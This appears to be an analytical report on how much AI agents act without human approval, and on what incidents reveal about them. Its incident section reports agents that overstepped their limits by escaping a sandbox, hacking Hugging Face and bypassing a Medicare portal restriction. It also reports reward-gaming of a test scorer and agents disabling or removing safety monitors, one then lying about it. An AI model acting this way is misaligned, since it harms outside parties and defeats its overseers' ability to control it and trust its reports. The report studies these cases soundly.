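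The ICRC wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, Al Bayan reports that the ICRC proposes limits on the kinds of target, the area and the length of time a weapon stays active, as well as a reliable way to switch it off. These limits address the risk that an attack is unlawful even though the weapon hits exactly the person it selected. A fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders gains legal protection within seconds, and recognising this may depend on understanding a gesture.

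### Trading and payments

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell within minutes to about 9% below its previous close, then quickly recovered most of the loss. American regulators later examined the role of a program that a fund company was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

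High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. A five-second pause in the futures market helped stop this cycle, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Others have disputed how much of the crash that one program explains. But the "flash crash" shows that software with fixed rules can have large effects when it acts faster than people can respond. None of these programs needed to devise a plan, and a person had chosen the selling rule in advance.

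The best recent data on AI agents handling money cover payments rather than trading. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analysis company Chainalysis found more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain linked to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The payments use x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. According to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, a developer gives an agent a budget, and the agent spends it on computing power, data, programming tools or other AI models without asking for approval each time.

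More than 87% of the payments were for between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports that x402 handled about 75 million payments in 30 days in July, worth $24 million, or 32 cents each on average. If that share held in July, the payments of up to ten cents came to at most roughly $6.5 million, and the other 13% of payments carried at least nearly three-quarters of the money. The number of payments is therefore a poor measure of how much money agents control.

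The growth rate is just as easy to misread, because almost any successful new service shows enormous growth if the count starts close to zero. The total was only about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 and has since multiplied by about 92,000. A payment through x402 also does not prove that an AI agent chose the purchase, because an ordinary script can use the protocol to buy the same data every minute.

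The change in how people set up wallets is more informative. The median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that developers now create wallets specifically for automated payments, whereas earlier developers mostly used wallets they already had.

Evidence on agents that trade is much weaker. iProUP reports that agents are beginning to operate in cryptocurrency markets and that one trading platform, Quote.Trade, now supports them. That support shows that agents can trade there, but not how much they trade or whether they move prices. Conventional trading software clearly influences markets, but no comparable measurement yet shows the same for agents that devise their own trades.

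### Prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated prescriptions for acne in Utah. A patient fills in a medical questionnaire and scans their face with an app. The software scores the acne, chooses a treatment based on the score and the patient's medical details, and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes patients with conditions such as pregnancy. If the software's confidence is too low, it refers the patient to a doctor.

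Doctors check the prescriptions in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, up to the 500th patient, the software sends the prescription and doctors review every case afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review only a sample.

Accounts differ on how often doctors review cases. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, whereas HealthDay describes weekly reviews followed by monthly samples. Less frequent reviews could let a repeated mistake go unnoticed for longer. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) puts the final sample at 10% of cases or more. If doctors reviewed only 10%, they would miss about nine out of ten isolated errors but have a good chance of noticing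 a frequent one.

To move to the next stage, the company must not only reach a set number of patients but also meet two standards described by Holland & Knight. The software's prescriptions must match the doctors' judgement at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops", meaning cases in which a patient should not get the drug at all. Even if it missed none in 100 patients, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence level. The test is weaker still if only a few of the 100 had a condition that should have stopped the prescription. *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, from the Utah broadcaster KSL, quotes the company's medical adviser as saying that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which would help if those cases resembled real patients.

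Utah has not declared the product safe, and its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and the other parties states that it is not an endorsement. The agreement lasts 12 months and suspends specified rules. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted AI could meet the standard for practising medicine alone. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replied in effect that acne creams are a sensible place to start, because the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

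An agreement can allow less supervision before supervision actually falls. An earlier Utah pilot lets software from Doctronic handle repeat prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* still placed that pilot in its first phase in mid-2026. In that phase, a clinician authorised every request, so the software was closer to advising than acting.

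### Narrow and broad autonomy

The four areas differ most in how quickly the systems act and where a person can intervene.

| System | Scope | Speed of action | Human check | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Driving within approved areas | Fractions of a second | Remote staff help when a car needs it | A wrong turn, yes; an injury, no |
| Autonomous weapon | Finding and attacking a type of target | Possibly seconds or less | A person activates it, but may not approve the target | No, after a strike |
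| Trading or payment software | Trades under set rules, or purchases within a budget | Fractions of a second to seconds | A person sets the rules or budget; an exchange can pause trading | Exchanges can cancel some trades; a blockchain payment usually needs a refund from the recipient |
| Prescribing app | Eight acne medicines | Slow, since the patient still has to collect and use the medicine | Doctors approve first, then review later, then sample | Mostly; the patient can stop treatment, though a reaction may already have occurred |

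Human checks on these systems differ in large part because some systems act faster than others. A doctor can review a prescription before the patient uses the medicine, but a driverless taxi brakes too quickly for a remote worker to approve it each time. People have to set limits on fast systems beforehand, such as a service area, a spending budget or a list of permitted targets, and the quality of those limits then matters more than whether somebody is watching.

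These systems often have a lot of autonomy within one task. General-purpose software agents can do far more kinds of work, but the surveys of businesses suggest that people usually supervise them more closely. There are exceptions to both patterns, since the prescribing app began with a doctor approving everything and some browser agents work without asking.

One reason for the difference is that narrow tasks are easier to test. Regulators can compare a self-driving car's crashes per million miles with the rate for human drivers, and doctors can use a list of hard stops to see which mistakes to look for. But a coding agent may repair a web page and then reorganise a database, and a good record on the first job is weak evidence about the second. However, a system with a narrow task can still do irreversible harm, as an autonomous weapon might.

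The process for widening their scope also differs. Waymo needed a regulator's permission to serve more California counties, and Nolla would need Utah to amend its agreement before the app could prescribe anything outside the list. A developer can let a general-purpose agent spend money just by connecting a funded wallet.

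## Measuring how much agents do without human approval

Researchers can survey managers about what their agents may do alone, but some managers don't know. Researchers also have three more direct methods. They can read the program that runs an agent to see which steps need a person's approval, watch the agent in a test to see how far it gets without help, or check records of real use to see how often people step in. These methods can give very different answers about the same agent, because people may closely watch an agent that could work alone, or approve all its requests without reading them.

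### Reading the program

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores agents by inspecting their orchestration code, without running them. This code is the software around the model that connects it to tools and determines when to consult a person. The paper tests the method on applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents, and rates five attributes on a three-level scale.

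| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools, set up in advance | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Open access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, but with a maximum number of rounds | No set end |
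| Human in the loop | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user about when to stop | Agent never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most of these levels correspond to a setting in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Inspecting the code therefore takes little effort, and the agent can't do damage because it doesn't have to be run. Cihon and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually grade every open-source AutoGen application this way.

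Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight applications got the highest level for actions and seven got it for human in the loop, but none got it for observability, since all ten kept some kind of log or display. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. For actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools that the framework's settings don't reveal. This is a serious weakness because what an agent can do depends mostly on its tools.

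An oversight setting also reveals little about how much each approval covers. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. In some applications, one agent talks to the user while others work without asking anybody, so an inspector could find a human in the loop who sees very little of the work. Most of the developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so the people who write a framework may decide much of the autonomy of the agents that others build with it.

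### Watching agents in tests

Tests can reveal behaviour that nobody could predict from the code. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an independent evaluator, runs them. Its staff connect a model to tools, place it in a task environment and let it work until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They run each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and then check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a task scored as a success without doing what was intended. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

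Nobody steps in during such a test, and mistakes have no consequences outside it, so it measures what an agent can do alone rather than what its users would allow. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Anthropic's records of real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions between people and agents, drawn from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow whole sessions. In the API data, they could see only individual tool calls, which they could not reliably link into sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves, and they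 checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

The researchers measured the length of each Claude Code turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so only a tiny minority of turns got much longer.

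The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the mix of work, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Three months of growth followed by a dip is a poor basis for a forecast.

At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people at 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People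 who distrust the tool are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so auto-approval may be higher in that group partly because they have stopped using it.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

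Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The rise in success makes the result more convincing, because fewer interventions alone could mean that people had stopped paying attention. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users of the company's own tool.

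The API data cover more kinds of work. They come from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls.

| Type of tool call | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Any other single field, such as customer service, sales or finance | A few per cent at most |
| Agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
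| Action appears irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

The sample counts actions rather than agents or users, so a coding agent that edits 100 files counts 100 times, while an agent that sends one email counts once. This overstates the share of agents doing software work. The 73% figure for human involvement is probably also too high. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was. At least 27% of the actions therefore seem to have happened without anyone involved, although a customer's staff may have reviewed some of the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. People were involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest.

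At a rate of 0.8%, about 8,000 of every million actions are irreversible. Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

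### Do people hold agents back?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason it gives is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

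The comparison with METR is misleading because the two numbers measure different things. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long an AI can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters:

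- METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes of human work.
- An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish that task in about 41 minutes, almost the same as the 42-minute turn.
- An agent that works three times as fast would need about 96 minutes, more than twice as long as the turn.

So whether there is a gap depends on how fast the agent works, and METR gives no exact figure for this because it varies so much with the set-up. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Besides, few people would leave an agent alone with an important task that it fails half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the numbers are not directly comparable, but still uses them together to suggest that agents do less on their own than they can.

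Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* makes the error outright, predicting from METR's trend that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours by the end of 2026. Its own data are more useful. Jellyfish sells software for tracking engineers' productivity, and in its records of customers using Claude Code in spring 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted 94 minutes. This does not show that the figure has doubled since January, because Jellyfish has different customers and defines a turn differently. Its count also includes idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

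The Jellyfish data also weaken the argument from smooth growth. When customers began using a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, its longest turns rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90, within the previous model's range. A new release can therefore change the figure quickly, at least for a while. Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average across all users, which could hide such a jump if people switched models at different times.

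Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the work. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was 12 when the user seemed to be an expert in the subject and five when the user seemed to be a novice.

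In the same study, when users had at least intermediate expertise, 91% to 92% of sessions achieved at least part of what the user wanted, but only 28% to 33% met a stricter standard that required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Some of the other sessions probably succeeded without leaving such evidence, but a user who can't easily tell whether the work is right has good reason to check it before the agent continues. If autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue, people may be deliberately allowing agents less autonomy than is possible.

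### The Fermat project

The strongest evidence that agents can work alone for far longer than 45 minutes comes from mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. They wrote about 13 million lines.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one line that set the goal. After a small team started the run, human guidance was mainly occasional comments on priorities from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as telling the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents broke the proof into about 30,000 smaller statements, proved them and reviewed each other's work. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false statement, but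 another agent found a counterexample before any of them had built on it. The team later recompiled the whole proof and ran two independent checking programs, which accepted it.

On the five-level scale of autonomy, this is close to level 5, where the user only observes. But people had chosen the goal, and mathematicians had already worked out how to reach it. The agents also depended heavily on their set-up. Anthropic reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which.

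In November, Anthropic reported a second run without that platform, using an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), one lead agent directed 999 helpers with almost no human involvement. Within ten minutes, it had set up a shared database for handing out tasks and recording results. One agent estimated the chance of finishing the hardest part at below 1%. The lead agent later assigned about 750 helpers to that part, and they proved it after splitting it into 2,418 subtasks.

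The second team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the first team's time, although people directed it less. Running time alone would make it look much less autonomous. Comparing their speeds is not entirely fair, since the second team started with 59 intermediate statements to aim for, plus definitions and 47 proved results from the first run.

Both runs support Anthropic's claim about unused autonomy, but only for work that a computer can check. Lean rejected faulty proofs automatically, so nobody had to approve each step. In law or medicine, by contrast, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. The agents' task also gave them little influence outside the project, and a bad proof would mostly waste computing time.

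A few long runs have involved work that is harder to check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes more than 1,000 agents that built a prototype operating system in eight days. Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* describes an agent that was asked to write a research paper and given no further direction. According to the model's own report, the run lasted nearly 15 hours and used more than 80 agents. These examples show that long unsupervised runs are possible, but they give little evidence of how often the results are good enough to use without checking.

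### Unread approvals and missing users

Records of human involvement count a click on "approve" even if the person has not read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more carefully than individual commands.

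Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous requests. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful.

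An automatic check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have helped little in this experiment. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that constant requests wear people down, but he points out that the automatic check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that don't stop for approval can do more work.

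On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless users or administrators had chosen another setting. In this mode a program, rather than a person, checks each action, which gives the agent more autonomy even if the check makes it safer. The change also means that measurements from before and after that date aren't directly comparable. If the share of actions without human approval has risen since August, much of the rise may reflect Anthropic's choice of default rather than growing trust among users.

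People can also review an agent's work after the agent finishes. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests that significant public projects on GitHub accepted in May and early June 2026. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and the person who gave the agent its task may have read the code without recording a review.

Anthropic's studies cover only its own customers, and its API study leaves out tasks that only a few of them perform, which may include some of the most unusual and risky uses. The length of a single agent's turn also doesn't show whether someone is supervising several agents at once, which can leave less attention for each one. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged group of users started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of those between the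 median and the 90th percentile.

Anthropic's June study also excludes non-interactive sessions, in which Claude Code runs without exchanging messages with a person. People are least likely to be watching these sessions, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. The company has yet to develop a way to measure them.

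## Using incidents as evidence of what agents can affect

Records of ordinary use show how often agents work without approval, but they seldom show what that work changed in the outside world. Incidents are more informative about these effects because, when an agent gets into a system it was never meant to touch, someone usually works out what happened, when, and what damage the agent did.

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that an agent had the access and ability to cause a particular effect. It cannot show how often agents cause such effects, because people don't write incident reports about runs in which nothing went wrong. The damage also does not show what the agent was trying to do. The best evidence of that is usually the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, though this text may not reflect everything that drives the model's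 behaviour.

Four questions help in comparing cases: who set the goal, what the agent did unasked, who noticed, and what was damaged.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

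The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

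People had given the agents the original goal of passing the test, but nobody told them to attack another company. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced a security breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and it publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. In early July, a security team repaired the affected system after an outage, which happened to wipe the message board. The managers did not know how significant the board was, so the tests resumed and the agents rebuilt it.

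The agents gained extensive access, but the known direct damage was limited. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and internal credentials. They also got into computing space a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, and, according to Axios, into a user's account at another service. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

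A list of the stolen files would not show why the agents broke in, and early reports gave a different motive from the one investigators later found. In late July, The Decoder described the agents as trying to steal solutions to the test. A month later, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so they could fool the automatic scorer. Many could already produce the hidden data by cheating, but in their chains of thought they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that some agents joined for other reasons, such as looking for solutions or obtaining shared credentials.

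METR's finding on motive has weaknesses. The investigators had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to be involved. They warn that these agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR investigated and could remove confidential material. But few other incidents come with more than 1,000 unedited chains of thought, and METR's conclusion is much better supported than a guess based on the damage.

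OpenAI responded by locking away the internal model and pausing some of its training. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors its strongest models' chain of thought whenever it trains or tests them with tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

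On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

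### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia during an internal test of its abilities. When it was denied access to some information on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, the agent bypassed the restriction. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

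The delay in discovering and reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage did. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of its agents' past activity. The Hugging Face break-in had prompted that review, so without that attack the breach might have stayed unknown for much longer. OpenAI took another 30 days to notify the government, by writing to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

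The United States may require faster reporting in some cases. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. The bill would cover only incidents that pose an acute risk to national security, so one involving a portal of health statistics would probably not qualify.

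### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website without permission. In the other, an agent looking up public data accessed and changed internal systems. In another of the four cases, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it was not authorised to use.

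These cases are a selection. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Another example of a familiar fault would therefore be less likely to appear than the first example of a new one. The list helps show what agents can do, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

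Four days later, OpenAI disclosed two more cases, in which agents weakened the systems that monitor them. On 3 October, an employee asked an agent to create test tasks from staff feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without sending any messages. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the agent used the ban on messages as a reason to stop automatic alerts to the security team. On 6 October, another agent removed a monitor from a program it was migrating, then falsely told the user that it had not.

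Both agents were doing internal coding tasks, and neither hacked an outside company. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that OpenAI did not place the cases in its most severe category. But the cases show that an agent can affect the safeguards meant to catch its mistakes.

The agents' reasons are less clear. Both considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. An agent that takes instructions too literally could act the same way as one that tends to avoid monitoring and looks for excuses. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to avoid monitoring, and these could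 provide better evidence than two isolated cases.

### Misuse by people

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. After detecting the campaign in September, Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

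The agents in that campaign worked with a great deal of autonomy, but towards goals that people had given them. The cases differ as follows:

| Case | Who set the goal? | What did agents do unasked? | Who noticed? | What was damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI set the test; agents chose the attack | Broke into another company | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Private data and credentials exposed |
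| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI staff | Got around a refusal | OpenAI, 54 days later | Non-public files accessed |
| Monitoring, October 2026 | OpenAI staff | Stopped alerts; removed a monitor | OpenAI | Oversight weakened during internal work |
| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Human attackers | Overstated some results | Anthropic | A few organisations breached |

Companies can reduce misuse by checking customers and refusing harmful requests, but these measures would not have stopped the Medicare breach, which began with a harmless research question from OpenAI's own staff. That kind of incident calls for tighter limits on access and closer monitoring.

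The Vanguard USA reports that three American agencies published voluntary guidance in October on incidents during the training and testing of what they call super intelligence. Their definition of a control incident requires significant "uninstructed actions" by the AI agents. An attack that agents carried out on their operators' instructions would not count, however much damage it did.

### The missing denominator

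Driverless taxis have a crash rate per mile, but incidents involving AI agents have no such denominator. The number that the public hears about depends on four things multiplied together:

reported incidents = agent runs × share that go wrong × share noticed × share published

Of the three shares, only the share of runs that go wrong describes how agents behave. If agent runs had grown sixfold between March and September 2026, as agents' pull requests on GitHub did, and all three shares had stayed the same, reported incidents would also have grown sixfold. If companies had also become twice as likely to notice each incident, reports would have grown twelvefold, with no change in the share of runs that go wrong.

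OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and a roughly fivefold rise over the period. The cases increased faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, which suggests that public attention does not explain the whole rise. But use of agents such as Claude Code was also growing quickly, which may explain part of it. The 698 cases are about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this does not measure how often agents scheme, because people are more likely to share strange conversations.

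Publication dates can create false trends. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reported nine cases on OpenAI's page in late September. About three weeks later, in mid-October, there were 19, although most of the events were months old. Sorting cases by event date is better, but recent months will then seem to have had fewer incidents than they did, because companies have not yet found or published all of them.

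Incident databases also depend on who discloses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 21 come from safety documents that Anthropic published and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more detail will have more entries, so the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also found more than 100 solutions that cheated in its own tests, but included only the most interesting cases. It cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

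The OECD runs a broader monitor that uses news reports and AI-generated labels. It lists incidents, in which harm has occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is listed as a hazard even though no agent had done anything. The labels can also be imprecise. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) names Modal as one of the breached companies, but METR found that the agents had compromised a Modal customer, not Modal's own infrastructure.

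Outsiders sometimes discover incidents that companies have not made public. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a wiki, many of which shared tips for cheating and for hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that there is no clear standard yet for reporting such misbehaviour. The researchers could find these edits because the wiki was public, but they could not have found similar activity on a company's private servers.

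Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", about four times the number on OpenAI's page in October. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), these are occasions when OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing, so 80 is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

A useful incident rate would need the number of runs in a particular setting, a fixed definition of an incident and equally thorough monitoring throughout. OpenAI has come close to this for its internal coding agents. AINews reports that the company used a model to review tens of millions of their runs, and that the most common kinds of misbehaviour each affected less than 1% of activity. A fault in 0.1% of ten million runs would still occur 10,000 times. The review covered more than 99.9% of the coding agents'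 activity, but OpenAI was not running such monitors on the July tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A low rate in one setting can therefore be a poor guide to the risk in another.

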